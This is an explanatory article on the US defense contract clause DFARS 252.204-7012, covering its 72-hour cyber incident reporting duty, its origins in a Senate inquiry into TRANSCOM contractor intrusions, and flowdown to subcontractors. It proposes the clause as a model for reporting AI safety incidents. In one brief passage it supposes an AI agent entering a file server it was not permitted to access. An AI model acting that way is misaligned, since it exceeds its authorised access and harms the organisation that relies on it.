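# Defense cyber incident reporting rules as a model for AI incident reporting

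## Why did the Pentagon start requiring contractors to report hacks?

DFARS 252.204-7012, a clause in US defense contracts, requires companies that agree to it to protect certain unclassified military information on their computers and to report cyber incidents to the Department of Defense within 72 hours of discovering them. A cyber incident is an action taken through computer networks that compromises, or may harm, a system or the information in it. Companies must also pass these duties to suppliers that handle the same information and hold their outside cloud providers to comparable terms. AI models now reach the government in much the same way, through contractors and cloud services, so a similar clause might be able to make the companies that train those models report safety incidents.

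The Department of Defense, headquartered at the Pentagon, now also calls itself the Department of War. An executive order made this a secondary title in September 2025, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War* (2025). In late October 2026, the name still depended on that order, and bills to put it into law were pending in Congress, according to EconoTimes' *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put 'Department of War' Name Into Law*.

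### How the government binds its suppliers

Federal agencies buy goods and services under a common rulebook, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which supplies standard clauses for officials to put into contracts. The Defense Department adds its own rules in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which includes clause 252.204-7012.

The company that signs a contract with the government is the prime contractor. It buys parts, software and services from subcontractors, which have their own suppliers, so a large program can involve several tiers of companies. Only the prime contractor has a contract with the government. The government imposes requirements on the others through flowdown, which means the prime contractor must copy a clause of its own contract into its contracts with suppliers, and they must copy it into theirs.

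Changing a standard clause is usually slow. The department publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and issues a final rule, often years later. If it finds urgent reasons to act sooner, it can issue an interim rule that takes effect immediately and take comments afterward. An agency can also use a class deviation, an instruction that changes the rules for a whole class of contracts before any formal rulemaking.

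### What the Senate found at Transportation Command

US Transportation Command (TRANSCOM) moves American troops and equipment around the world, largely on aircraft and ships owned by private companies. Commercial airlines supplied more than 90 percent of the military's capacity to move passengers, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into Cyber Intrusions Affecting U.S. Transportation Command Contractors*, adopted in March 2014 and released that September. Commercial vessels carried 95 percent of its dry cargo in 2012. Most of the paperwork for this transport traveled over unclassified networks, many of them privately owned. An adversary that wanted to slow an American deployment therefore had good reason to break into the networks of an airline or shipping line, and some had done so. In 2012 the Chinese military compromised several systems on a commercial ship under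 contract to TRANSCOM.

In 2010, TRANSCOM began adding a clause to its information technology contracts that required companies to report certain intrusions. This may have been the first attempt by any part of the department to get this information by contract. TRANSCOM extended the clause to transportation contracts in October 2012, and by the end of that year it covered more than 80 prime contractors and subcontractors.

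By August 2013, after almost three years under the clause, contractors had filed two reports. A transportation company filed one, about computers in Africa and China, and an airline filed the other. Both companies told the committee that they did not think their contracts required the report, and the airline said it had filed "out of an abundance of caution."

To check whether there were only two reports because there had been few intrusions, the committee's staff asked 11 of the contractors what intrusions they had seen in the first months of 2013. They also asked the FBI and several defense agencies what they knew about intrusions at 79 of the contractors in the year from June 2012. They found at least 20 successful intrusions by an "advanced persistent threat," the security industry's term for a skilled and patient attacker, usually backed by a government. All 20 were traced to China.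 The Senate Armed Services Committee's *SASC investigation finds Chinese intrusions into key defense contractors*, the press statement that accompanied the release, lists 11 from the survey of contractors and nine from government files. TRANSCOM knew of two, according to the full report's summary and formal conclusions, though the introduction says one. The true number of intrusions may be higher than 20, because eight of the 11 companies surveyed had noticed none, and the committee pointed out that this did not mean they had suffered none.

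The other three companies disclosed 32 intrusions, 11 of them by advanced persistent threats. One technology contractor accounted for 24 of the 32. Its contract included the reporting clause only as an option, which TRANSCOM had never exercised, so the company didn't have to report the incidents and never checked whether they would have qualified. A second technology contractor had four intrusions and thought the clause covered only a single network operated by a subcontractor, a reading TRANSCOM later called unreasonable. An airline also had four and judged that none met the reporting threshold, but told TRANSCOM about one anyway. Three-quarters of the disclosed intrusions were therefore exempt from the reporting requirement because the government had not activated it, a failure that is probably easier to repeat than evasion by contractors.

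Where the reporting duty did apply, its wording was unclear. The clause's opening required contractors to report intrusions that "affect" defense information on their unclassified systems, but its list of reportable events included any activity that gave an intruder access to a system holding such information. TRANSCOM intended the broader meaning, under which contractors had to report a break-in to such a system even if the intruder touched nothing. One airline took the opening words to mean that the intruder had to steal or corrupt the data. Another thought the clause covered only nonpublic information. None of the contractors that discussed the clause with the Senate Armed Services Committee read it as TRANSCOM did.

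Some contractors could not have complied even if they had read the clause correctly, because they did not know where their defense data was. When the prime contractor that monitored only its subcontractor's network checked further at the committee's request, it found contract documents on several subcontractor networks and on its own systems. The clause also called for reports of anything that appeared to be an advanced persistent threat, which it defined by the adversary's skill and patience, and these are hard for victims to judge. One company told the committee that it could not tell from the evidence whether four intrusions met the definition. The Defense Department later confirmed that all four did.

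The committee's second finding was that the rule's scope was too narrow, which clearer wording alone would not have fixed. Even as TRANSCOM understood it, the clause covered only systems that held or carried defense data when the intrusion happened. Such a rule can be said to have a data-based trigger, because the duty to report applies only when government data, or a system holding it, is affected. Many of TRANSCOM's airlines belonged to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, a program in which carriers promise aircraft for emergencies and get preference for peacetime military business in return. Some of them flew few or no military missions in a normal year and so held very little military data. TRANSCOM gives each airline points for the aircraft it commits, and in 2011 more than 57 percent of the points for long-range passenger flights belonged to airlines for which military flying was a tiny fraction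 of that year's business. A foreign government could have broken into those airlines' networks and stayed there until a war began, and the airlines would not have had to tell TRANSCOM.

The third cause was poor information sharing within the government. The FBI had notified 16 of the 79 contractors of 20 intrusions or other events, 15 of them linked to advanced persistent threats. Nine of the 15 were successful intrusions, and TRANSCOM knew of only one. A 2011 agreement required the FBI to tell the Defense Department when a foreign power targeted a defense contractor. Air Force investigators knew of 11 of the 15 events. They needed the FBI's permission to share the information, but the FBI received no request. The investigators told the committee that they gave priority to other cases because most of these reports described only deceptive emails and showed no clear link to the Air Force.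 The committee found no rule that would have stopped the agencies from telling TRANSCOM, although TRANSCOM had complained that information-sharing rules kept it uninformed. TRANSCOM also gave no one a list of the companies it cared about until January 30, 2014, when the inquiry was nearly over, and that list named every company under the clause without marking the critical ones.

Some contractors reported many incidents when reporting was voluntary. The Department of Defense Cyber Crime Center (DC3) ran a voluntary reporting scheme that had 98 member companies by December 2013. Nine of TRANSCOM's 79 contractors belonged to it for at least part of the year under study, and seven of those nine reported 146 incidents to DC3, including unsuccessful attempts. Ten were successful intrusions involving a network that stored defense information, and TRANSCOM knew of only one of them. By contrast,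 more than 80 companies told TRANSCOM almost nothing under contract. Confidentiality may partly explain the difference, since DC3 undertook to keep its members' names to itself as far as it could, though companies that join a voluntary scheme are presumably the ones most willing to report. Because the analyses that DC3 circulated normally left out the victim's name, TRANSCOM could not tell which of them concerned its own carriers. Voluntary reports could also be slow. Members agreed to report within 72 hours or as soon as reasonably practicable, but one took between four and nearly seven months.

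In response to the report, General Paul Selva, TRANSCOM's commander, said the command would contractually require its vendors to report breaches, according to Defense One's *After hacks, Transcom to require contractors to report data breaches*. Its contracts had nominally required this for four years. FCW's *Transportation Command upbeat in cyber progress report* recounted that in July 2015 Selva told the same committee that an FBI liaison now worked at the command's headquarters, and his nominated successor said the command's contracts provided for intrusion reports. Both generals were giving assurances to senators weighing their nominations. The more lasting changes came through legislation and the DFARS.

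### The laws and the rules

The inquiry was only partly responsible for the reporting rules. The Defense Department had proposed a reporting clause for all its contractors in June 2011, and Congress had legislated in January 2013, three months before the committee started asking questions.

That first law was section 941 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2013, the annual defense policy law. It is now section 393 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting on penetrations of networks and information systems of certain contractors* (2023). It directs the Secretary of Defense to require cleared defense contractors, meaning companies with permission to handle classified information, to report successful penetrations of their networks. More than 10,000 companies held such clearances. But the duty covers only networks containing information created by or for the department that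 the contractor must specially protect, so, like TRANSCOM's clause, it depends on what data the network holds. The Senate Armed Services Committee had itself put the provision into the act, but criticized this limit in its report. The committee was also concerned that the original text barred the department from sharing what it learned from a contractor's report with outside agencies such as the FBI unless the contractor agreed. In November 2015, Congress replaced that restriction with a list of permitted recipients, including law enforcement.

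The department finished its own rule in November 2013, while the inquiry was still running. The Department of Defense's *Safeguarding Unclassified Controlled Technical Information* (2013) created the first version of the defense clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, and extended mandatory reporting from one command's contracts to the whole department's. It set the 72-hour deadline and required contractors to pass the clause down to subcontractors at every tier, including commercial suppliers. The rule covered less than the 2011 proposal, which had applied to unclassified defense information broadly. After 49 sets of public comments, the department limited it to technical information with a military or space use, such as engineering drawings and source code. It estimated that 6,555 contractors held such information.

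The 2013 rule also kept some of the ambiguity that had caused problems for TRANSCOM's contractors. Again, the opening sentence required reports of incidents that affect the protected information, but the list below it covered any unauthorized access to a system that held the information. The department dropped the category of advanced persistent threats, however, so companies no longer had to guess who had attacked them. One commenter asked for a safe harbor for companies that report. The department refused, but it stated in the regulation that a properly reported incident is not, by itself, evidence of inadequate security.

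Congress responded to the inquiry in December 2014 with section 1632 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2015, now section 391 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting on cyber incidents with respect to networks and information systems*. It has the Secretary of Defense designate and notify "operationally critical contractors," companies that are essential sources of airlift, sealift or other logistical support for forces in a contingency. A designated company must report each cyber incident on any of its networks, whether or not defense data was there, and assess how the incident affects its ability to fulfill its contracts. The duty to report therefore depends on how much the military needs the supplier. To address the other failures, the act also required the Secretary to name one component to receive reports and to issue guidance for sharing them quickly inside the department.

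A year later Congress added protection from lawsuits for companies that comply with either section, except in cases of willful misconduct. In 2021 it extended the protection in section 391 to reports that operationally critical contractors make under the defense clause.

In August 2015, the Department of Defense added both statutes' requirements to the clause through an interim rule, *Network Penetration Reporting and Contracting for Cloud Services* (2015). It issued the rule without first taking public comment, citing among other reasons an urgent need to "gain awareness of the full scope of cyber incidents" against its contractors. The rule widened the duty to report. It made technical information part of a larger class called covered defense information, which is unclassified information that needs protection and is provided for, or produced or used in, a defense contract. Contractors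 now had to report any incident that harmed, or could harm, a system holding such information, which settled the old argument about whether an intruder had to touch the data. They also had to report incidents that could impair their operationally critical support, whether or not defense data was involved. Subcontractors now had to report directly to the department as well as to the prime contractor. The department expected the rule to apply to about 10,000 contractors and produce about 60,000 reports a year.

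The Department of Defense's final rule of October 2016, *Network Penetration Reporting and Contracting for Cloud Services* (2016), extended the requirements to cloud providers but narrowed them elsewhere. A contractor that stores covered defense information with an outside cloud provider must make sure the provider meets security requirements equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate, the government's middle tier for cloud services, and complies with the clause's reporting terms. Contractors now have to pass the clause on to subcontractors only when the subcontract involves covered defense information or operationally critical support. The department also exempted contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf products, after businesses complained that most commercial suppliers never need defense data to do their work.

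That complaint was fair for ordinary products, but the exemption fits AI poorly. A model developer, the company that trains a model, may sell it as a standard commercial product and reach an agency only through another company's cloud service. The developer may hold no government data and have no contract with the government. If its model does serious damage during internal testing, or an outsider steals the model, a rule with a data-based trigger requires no report, even though an agency may be relying on the model at the time. The developer is then in roughly the same position as the reserve airlines in 2013, for which Congress had to write a different kind of trigger.

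## What must a contractor do within 72 hours?

Under the Department of Defense's standard clause, *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), a contractor only has to report the incident to DC3 within 72 hours. The contractor must also look for compromised data, hand over malicious software, preserve evidence for at least 90 days and give government investigators access on request, but much of that work happens after the third day.

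### Which incidents count

Paragraph (a) defines covered defense information as military or space technical information whose distribution the government controls, or information in any other category of a government-wide registry of sensitive information. The information must also be linked to the contract. Either the department supplied it and marked or identified it in the contract, or the contractor collected, developed, received, used or stored it in support of the work.

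A contractor can therefore create covered defense information that no official has ever marked. For example, an engineer may create it by working out the tolerances of a torpedo part. The procedures attached to the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) require the military office that needs the work to tell the contracting officer, who manages the contract, when the work will involve covered defense information. The contracting officer must then make sure the work statement identifies that information. Even so, *Federal acquisition rewrite leaves cybersecurity confusion unresolved* (Kyzer, 2026) observed in June that contractors are still unsure what they must protect and who has to identify it.

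A covered contractor information system is an unclassified system that a contractor owns or operates, or that someone operates for it, and that processes, stores or transmits covered defense information. A single controlled drawing sent as an attachment can therefore make a company's ordinary email server a covered system. Paragraph (b) requires "adequate security" on covered systems. For most systems that contractors run for their own use, this means meeting at least the federal standard NIST SP 800-171. Paragraph (b) also sets the terms for outside cloud providers.

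A compromise is a disclosure of information to unauthorized people, or a breach of a system's security policy in which unauthorized disclosure, modification, destruction, loss or copying "may have occurred." It can be accidental or intentional. The definition of a cyber incident is broader because it also includes "an actual or potentially adverse effect" on a system or its information.

The definition of a cyber incident doesn't require an outside attacker, so an AI agent that got into a file server it was not supposed to enter could cause one. But the harm must be to a computer system or its information. If a model gave a user working instructions for making a pathogen, that would not be a cyber incident, however serious the result.

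Paragraph (c) narrows the duty to incidents that affect a covered contractor information system, the covered defense information on it, or the contractor's ability to provide support that the contract designates as operationally critical. A contractor must arguably report almost any sign of an intruder on a covered system, but it need not report even a disastrous break-in on a system that holds no covered defense information and supports no critical service.

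Failed attacks are harder to classify. DC3 says companies may voluntarily report exploitation attempts and phishing emails, as well as network compromises that do not affect department information. Yet contractors can choose "failed attempt" as an outcome on the mandatory form, according to DC3's *Defense Industrial Base Collaborative Information Sharing Environment Overview*. Presumably a contractor must report a failed attack that posed a real threat to a covered system, but not one that a spam filter caught. Neither the clause nor DC3's guidance contains a test for the cases in between.

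### The clock and the report

The 72 hours start when the contractor discovers the incident, however long the intruder has been inside. The clause does not define discovery. Suppose a security program raises an alert on Friday evening, an analyst reads it on Monday, and the company confirms a break-in on Wednesday. If the company starts counting on Wednesday, it risks reporting late, because a potentially adverse effect is enough to make something a cyber incident and the analyst probably knew enough on Monday. Friday is harder to defend as the starting point because no person had seen the alert, though a company that left its alerts unread for weeks would have trouble showing that it provided the adequate security required by paragraph (b).

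The 72 hours include nights and weekends, so a company that discovers an incident at 4 p.m. on a Friday must report it by 4 p.m. on Monday. The department does exclude weekends when it wants to. A neighboring clause gives contractors three business days to report banned telecommunications equipment that they find during a contract.

The contractor must review its systems for evidence that someone compromised covered defense information and identify the affected computers, servers, data and user accounts. The review must cover the systems involved in the incident and any others on the company's network that the intruder may have reached from them. Only the report has a deadline, although the clause lists the review first, which might suggest that the contractor should finish investigating before reporting. According to DC3's *DoD-Defense Industrial Base Collaborative Information Sharing Environment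 (DCISE)*, contractors must report as much of the required information as they can obtain within 72 hours and send anything they learn later in a follow-on report.

The form has 21 fields. The first ten identify the company, its contracts, its clearance level and the people responsible on both sides, and a careful company can prepare nearly all of this in advance. The others concern the incident:

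- the date of discovery and the location of the compromise
- the military programs, platforms or systems involved
- the effect on covered defense information and on operationally critical support
- the type of compromise, the attacker's method and the outcome
- a narrative, including technical traces that other companies could search for on their own networks

A contractor can list the type of compromise as unauthorized access, unauthorized release, "unknown" or "not applicable," and can also answer "unknown" for the outcome. A company can therefore file an accurate report while it still understands very little about the incident, which is probably necessary for the deadline to be realistic. Oddly, the form has a field for the date of discovery but none for the date the intrusion began, although DC3's separate list for cloud contractors includes both. Unless the contractor puts the earlier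 date in its narrative, the government cannot tell from the report how long the intruder went unnoticed.

To file, the contractor needs a medium assurance certificate, a digital credential that proves the sender's identity to the department's systems. Two approved companies, IdenTrust and WidePoint, issue them. A company that tries to open the reporting page without one gets a browser error, which it could easily mistake for an outage. DC3 offers an email address and a 24-hour hotline for companies in this position, so lacking a certificate is a poor reason not to report. Still, the problem can use up some of a small supplier's limited time.

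The website assigns each report a number, which a subcontractor must pass to the company above it.

### The evidence

If the contractor finds and isolates malicious software in connection with the incident, paragraph (d) requires it to submit the software to DC3 but sets no deadline. The contractor must not send the software to the contracting officer. DC3 forbids submission by email and provides an upload portal or a one-time link instead.

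Paragraph (e) requires the contractor to keep images of all the affected systems it has identified, along with relevant monitoring data and recordings of network traffic. An image is a complete copy of a machine's storage, including traces of deleted files that an ordinary backup would miss. After a break-in, a company naturally wants to wipe its machines and get back to work, but that would destroy the best evidence of what the intruder took. The clause lets the company rebuild once it has made the copies.

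The contractor must keep the evidence for at least 90 days, so that the department has time to request it or decline. The 90 days start when the contractor submits its report, while the 72 hours start when it discovers the incident. A contractor that reports late must therefore keep its evidence until a later date, and one that never reports has no end date for this duty.

Under paragraph (f), the department can request access to any further information or equipment necessary for a forensic analysis. The paragraph sets no other limit and no cutoff date for requests. Paragraph (g) covers damage assessments, in which the department works out how the loss affects its own programs. If the department decides to conduct one, the contracting officer will request the information the contractor has preserved.

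The department's procedures require requests for images or access to be in writing. They also require the contracting officer to check, before a damage assessment, that each contract named in the report contains the clause. If one does not, the assessment may count as a change to the contract, which could entitle the contractor to more money.

Under paragraph (k), contractors must still follow laws on interception and privacy in all this work. Recorded network traffic can include employees' private messages, so a contractor may need legal advice before handing the recordings over.

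Paragraph (l) preserves every other reporting duty the contractor has, and these are growing in number, so one break-in could soon require a company to file several reports with different agencies. Rules that would require contractors across the government to report breaches of sensitive information within 72 hours were close to completion in October 2026 (Starks, *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish*, 2026). A separate rule, under a 2022 law covering critical infrastructure such as pipelines, would require companies to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has sent the final version of that rule to the White House budget office for review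 (the law firm Wiley, *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*).

### What the government may do with a report

A company that reports a breach gives the government information that could embarrass it, help its competitors or suggest that its security was poor. Paragraphs (h) to (j) offer limited protection. The government must guard against unauthorized release of information that identifies the contractor or contains its trade secrets or other commercially sensitive information. The contractor is supposed to mark such information as far as it can.

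The department may share a contractor's information with organizations whose work the incident may affect, organizations that can help diagnose or contain it, law enforcement and counterintelligence agencies, and support contractors that help the government handle the reports. It may also share the information for national security purposes, such as defending other military suppliers.

Those limits apply to information that was not "created by or for DoD," which would normally include the company's own files. But paragraph (c) classes the incident report as information created by or for the department, and paragraph (j) allows the government to use such information for "any other lawful Government purpose or activity." The report therefore has the weakest protection, although it is the document most likely to contain an admission. DC3 confirms that law enforcement agencies have access to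 mandatory reports. It anonymizes voluntary reports and identifies the company only if the company consents.

Support contractors may use what they learn from another company's report only to advise or assist the government on cyber incidents, and their employees must be bound by nondisclosure obligations. If a support contractor breaks these rules, the company that filed the report can sue it for damages.

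Section 204.7302(d) of the Department of Defense's *Subpart 204.73* also keeps the 2013 rule that a reported incident is not, by itself, evidence of inadequate security. The contracting officer must consult the cybersecurity office of the relevant part of the department before assessing compliance, and must consider the incident as part of an overall assessment.

Under the rule, a report cannot prove a violation, but it can start an inquiry that does. After a report arrives, DC3 emails it to the contracting officers named on the form, who alert the military offices concerned. Any of those offices can request an assessment of the contractor's compliance. The contracting officer must then ask the company to describe how it had implemented the security standard, to judge whether any safeguards were inadequate or missing at the time. The rule also appears only in the regulations, as an instruction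 to officials, and not in the clause, so it is not a term of the contract. It gives companies with sound security a reason to report promptly but offers little protection to those whose security was poor.

### Whether the rules survived the 2026 rewrite

The department recently moved these rules from DFARS subpart 204.73 to a new part 240. It created the new part through a class deviation, as part of a government-wide effort to shorten the procurement rulebooks. The Department of War's *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations* dates the deviation to December 18, 2025. According to JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*, the rules changed only slightly and the defense clause kept its number.

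A comparison of the old text with Revision 2 of the deviation, from July 2026, supports that description. The rule on reported incidents, now in section 240.370-3(d), states that an official "must not" treat a report by itself as evidence of inadequate security. The old version had "shall not," which means the same thing. The department reissued paragraphs (c) to (l) of the clause unchanged. Elsewhere it updated a cross-reference and specified Revision 2 of the security standard, but neither change affects reporting.

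The move caused a small cross-reference error. The new rule directs contracting officers to procedures in section 240.370-8, but the procedures attached to the July revision have no such section, and the relevant instruction is in 240.370-4. Kiteworks' *CMMC Phase 2 Pause* reports that Revision 3 followed on September 3 and left the clause in force. Hive Systems' *No, CMMC Wasn't Pushed to 2028* lists corrected cross-references among Revision 3's changes but mentions no changes to incident reporting. Both companies sell compliance services to contractors.

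The protection for those who report incidents therefore remains in place, but for now it depends on an agency instruction. This deviation from the rules lasts until the department rescinds it or makes it part of the permanent rules.

### An example, from Monday to day 90

Suppose a small engineering company designs pumps for Navy ships, keeps controlled drawings on a file server, and already has a certificate. At 9 a.m. on Monday, August 3, 2026, an administrator notices that an engineer's account opened the server overnight while the engineer was on vacation.

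| Date | What the company knows | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, August 3, 9 a.m. | Someone used the account to enter a covered system. Nobody knows whether any files left. | The clock starts. Staff disconnect the server, save the network logs and begin copying the disks. |
| Tuesday, August 4 | The account also reached two laptops and the billing server. One laptop contains an unfamiliar remote-control program. | Staff review and copy all four machines and isolate the program. |
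| Wednesday, August 5, 4 p.m. | About four gigabytes left the network. The contents are unknown. | The company files its report, describing the effect on covered defense information as unknown, and uploads the program to DC3. |
| Thursday, August 6, 9 a.m. | Nothing new. | The 72 hours end. |
| Monday, August 17 | The intruder first got in during June, and the stolen files included pump drawings. | The company files a follow-on report. |
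| Thursday, September 10 | The Navy wants to examine the evidence. | The company receives a written request and sends copies of the images. |
| Tuesday, November 3 | The company still doesn't know who the intruder was. | The 90 days from the first report end. |

On Wednesday the company did not know whether the intruder had the drawings, which was what the Navy cared about most. Waiting to find out would have made the report 11 days late. The company met its deadline by reporting with that field unresolved, which gave the Navy 12 days' warning that someone else might have its pump designs.

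If the company counted the 90-day retention period from discovery, it would delete its copies on November 1, two days too early. The clause doesn't specify whether the follow-on report of August 17 restarts the period, so a cautious company would keep everything until at least November 15, and longer if the Navy was still assessing the damage.

The billing server holds no covered defense information. The company had to examine it only because the same intruder had entered the file server. If the intruder had reached only the billing server, and that server had no connection to the machines with the drawings, the clause would not have required the company to tell the Navy anything.

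## How does the reporting duty pass to subcontractors?

A supplier has to report under the defense clause only if its own contract contains the clause, so the duty depends on contractors at every tier including the clause in their subcontracts. Paragraph (m) of the Department of Defense's *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024) sets the rules for this flowdown.

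Suppose the pump company from the earlier example is a subcontractor that sells pumps to a shipbuilder, which holds the Navy contract. The company sends a controlled drawing of the impeller, the part that spins, to a small machine shop and buys ordinary bolts from a manufacturer.

### What paragraph (m) requires

The shipbuilder must work out whether the pump subcontract will involve covered defense information or operationally critical support. The pump design is covered defense information, so the shipbuilder has to include the clause in the subcontract, changing only the names of the parties. The copied clause includes paragraph (m), so the pump company has the same duty toward the machine shop, and the shop has it toward anyone it sends the drawing to. The clause doesn't limit the number of tiers.

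Paragraph (m) covers subcontracts and "similar contractual instruments," which the clause doesn't define. Presumably the phrase stops a company from avoiding the duty by calling its subcontract a purchase order. A different paragraph covers outside cloud providers.

Companies objected to the ban on alterations because it kept them from negotiating terms to suit their own arrangements. But if they could negotiate, a supplier with enough bargaining power could extend the 72-hour reporting deadline to two weeks. According to the Department of Defense's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) regarding the implementation of DFARS Subpart 204.73* (2020), the department also wanted a single approach instead of the many clauses its offices might otherwise write.

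The reporting duty can cover suppliers that hold no military secrets if they provide operationally critical support. The department's examples of such support include trucking, barges, and local purchases of fresh fruit and vegetables for deployed forces.

### Commercial and off-the-shelf products

Paragraph (m) applies to subcontracts for commercial products and services, but the department exempts contracts solely for off-the-shelf products. A commercial product is one that companies sell, or are about to sell, on the open market, and it remains commercial if the seller modifies it for the government. An off-the-shelf product is a commercial product that has sold in substantial quantities and that the government receives unmodified.

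The bolts in the example are off-the-shelf. If the Navy needed them made to a controlled specification, they might still be commercial, but the clause would apply to the manufacturer's subcontract because the manufacturer would have to see the specification.

The exemption is an instruction to contracting officers about the government's own contracts, and paragraph (m) doesn't repeat it. This rarely matters, because a company that sells standard bolts, for example, has no need for protected information. According to the Department of Defense, the clause does not apply to a company that sells only unmodified products, even if a customer has put the clause in the contract.

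Federal law limits how far new contracting requirements apply to commercial purchases, unless an official decides that an exemption would be against the government's interest. The Department of Defense's procurement director made that decision for the defense clause. In the 2016 rule, the department reasoned that the loss of protected information does the same harm under any kind of contract.

When a company modifies a commercial product for the department, the clause protects only the information about the modification. It does not cover the standard product or its ordinary documentation, even if a standard manual has a restrictive label on its cover. By the same reasoning, if a model developer adapted its commercial model for a military customer, the clause might protect the details of the adaptation but not the underlying model.

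### Why the prime contractor gets only a number

Suppose the machine shop finds malicious software on a workstation in the same system as the server holding the impeller drawing. The shop's antivirus program missed the software, which has not run. According to the Department of Defense, this is a cyber incident even if the workstation holds no covered defense information, because an intruder could use the software to move across the system. If the antivirus program had caught the file during the download, the shop would have had no incident to report.

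The shop must report directly to the government within 72 hours. The reporting website assigns the report a number, which the shop gives to the pump company "as soon as practicable." The pump company then gives the number to the shipbuilder. The Department of War kept this arrangement when it rewrote the rules in 2026.

The 2015 interim rule required subcontractors to report to the government and the prime contractor at the same time. Some commenters said this violated subcontractors' confidentiality, and others wanted a limit on what subcontractors had to tell the prime contractor. Prime contractors, by contrast, said that direct reporting to the government made subcontractors harder to control and kept the prime contractor from learning about an incident and helping the Department of Defense with it. The department's 2016 rule required subcontractors to give prime contractors only the incident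 report number and left the companies to negotiate whether to share more.

Direct reporting protects the machine shop's business. A report can reveal weak security, trade secrets or the names of other customers, and a supplier's customer on one contract may be its competitor on the next. Direct reporting also keeps the companies above the shop from delaying the report or toning it down. It is faster too, since a report that had to pass through three companies, each with its own lawyers, would probably take more than three days.

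But the shipbuilder learns from the number only that a supplier somewhere below it has reported an incident, not what the intruder took, how the intruder got in or whether the pumps will be late. The shipbuilder may need those facts to check its own network, especially if it exchanges files with the pump company. It may also need them to judge whether it must file its own report, for instance if the incident affects its ability to provide operationally critical support.

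The Navy gets the full report through DC3 if the machine shop names the right contract and official, though a company that far down the chain may not know either. The Navy may then know more about the shop's problem than the shipbuilder does. The clause allows the department to share some details with the shipbuilder but does not require it to, so a careful prime contractor will negotiate a separate term obliging its suppliers to tell it more.

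### Who decides what is protected

The second interim rule, from December 2015, required companies to include the clause in any subcontract that would involve a covered contractor information system. The 2016 rule changed the test to whether the supplier's work will involve covered defense information, so a company now considers what information the supplier needs for the job. The Department of Defense expected this to "significantly decrease" the number of small subcontractors working toward compliance unnecessarily. The clause also stopped applying to suppliers that do only fundamental research, which by definition involves no covered defense information.

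Under the new test, each company must decide whether the information it sends to a supplier "retains its identity" as covered defense information. The impeller drawing clearly does. A note giving only the diameter and thickness of a gasket is harder to classify, and the clause doesn't specify how much detail a company must remove before the protection ends.

Several commenters argued that contractors should not have to make these decisions and that the rule should cover only information the department had marked. One predicted that different companies would reach different answers. Another asked for a central process to settle doubtful cases and a standard for judging whether a contractor's decision was reasonable.

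The department provided neither. It agreed that it must mark or identify the information it supplies, but said that contractors share the work and must recognize the information they create themselves. A company that is unsure can consult the contracting officer. That is easy enough for the shipbuilder, which deals with that official regularly. The pump company has no contract with the Navy but must make the same decision about the machine shop.

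The Department of Defense also advises prime contractors to send suppliers as little protected information as they can. This limits what an attacker can steal from a supplier, but it also reduces reporting. If the pump company removed all controlled information from the drawing, the clause would not require the shop to report a break-in, even one that stopped it from making impellers for a month, unless the contract designated its work as operationally critical.

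### Where the chain breaks

Passing the duty down can go wrong before the pump company signs its subcontract. If the Navy's contract doesn't identify the covered defense information or explain how to mark what contractors produce, or if the pump company forgets to mark the impeller drawing, the machine shop receives what looks like an ordinary drawing. The information may still be protected, but the shop has no obvious reason to think a break-in concerns the government. The department advises contractors that discover unidentified protected information to contact the contracting officer.

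A company can also leave the clause out of a subcontract. If the pump company does so, it breaks its agreement with the shipbuilder, but the machine shop has not agreed to report anything. The suppliers below the shop have not agreed to either, because the shop has no paragraph (m) to pass on. One omission therefore leaves a whole branch of the supply chain without a reporting duty, and the companies on that branch may never know the clause was left out.

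Prime contractors can't prevent this by putting the clause in every subcontract, because a rule the department published in November 2023 prohibits them from including federal contract clauses in subcontracts unless the regulations require it, according to LexBlog. The rule concerns commercial purchases, where contractors were probably most tempted to copy every clause. A company that buys both custom and commercial parts has to decide separately for each part whether to include the clause.

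Some suppliers refuse the clause. Carter and Starling (2024) explained in training material for contractors that flowdown clauses can greatly affect the price and risk of a subcontract. A machine shop that earns a tenth of its income from defense work may decide that the security requirements cost too much. The department allows companies to include compliance costs in their prices, but it has refused to subsidize small businesses.

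Commenters asked in 2016 whether a prime contractor could still hire a supplier that refused the clause. The Department of Defense replied only that covered defense information "shall not be on that subcontractor's information system." The pump company could find another shop, or perhaps give this one paper drawings. This answer works for data but not for operationally critical support. A trucking company that refuses the clause may have no protected information to withhold, and the department did not say what the prime contractor should do in that case.

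Foreign suppliers may be willing to accept the clause but unable to comply. In 2020 the Department of Defense acknowledged that some countries' laws or agreements could conflict with the requirements to report incidents directly to it, send it malicious software or give it access to equipment. The department, which had written its procurement rules mainly for American companies, said it was working through these conflicts country by country.

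The government can do little about these failures directly, because it has no contract with the lower tiers. When commenters asked how it would enforce flowdown below the first tier, the department replied that prime contractors should do so, and it holds them responsible for protecting covered defense information throughout their supply chains. But the shipbuilder has no contract with the machine shop either. It can only put pressure on the pump company and rely on it to do the same to the shop.

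### How far down the government looks

Since 2019 the government has been able to check part of this through the Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees contractors' performance. The agency already reviewed how large contractors chose and managed their suppliers, and a January 2019 memorandum asked it to add cybersecurity to those reviews, according to Bradley Arant Boult Cummings' *DCMA to Audit Compliance With DFARS Cyber Flowdown Requirements*. Reviewers now look at a contractor's procedures for passing marking requirements to "Tier 1 Level Suppliers" and for checking those suppliers' compliance. The agency's revised guidebook requires contractors to "validate" that their subcontractors' systems can receive and protect covered defense information, according to Crowell & Moring's *DCMA's Cybersecurity Oversight Takes Shape* (2019).

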